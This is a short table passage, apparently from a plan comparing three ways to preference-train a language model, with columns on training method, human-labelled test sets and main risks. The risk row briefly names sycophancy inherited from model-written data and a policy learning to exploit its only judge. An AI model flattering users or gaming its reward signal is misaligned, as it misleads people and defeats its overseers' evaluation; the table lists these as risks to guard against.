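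| Training method | DPO (E) | Online DPO, after ordinary DPO if answers become short or brittle (E) | Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the comparisons (J) |
| Human-labelled test set | 300 pairs, one crowdworker each (J) | 400 pairs, three specialists each (J) | 1,000 pairs, three specialists each, with facts checked (J) |
| Main risk | The model copies the habits of the models that wrote and labelled its data, including sycophancy (E) | The policy learns to exploit its only judge (E) | The contract ends before the data improve the model (J) |
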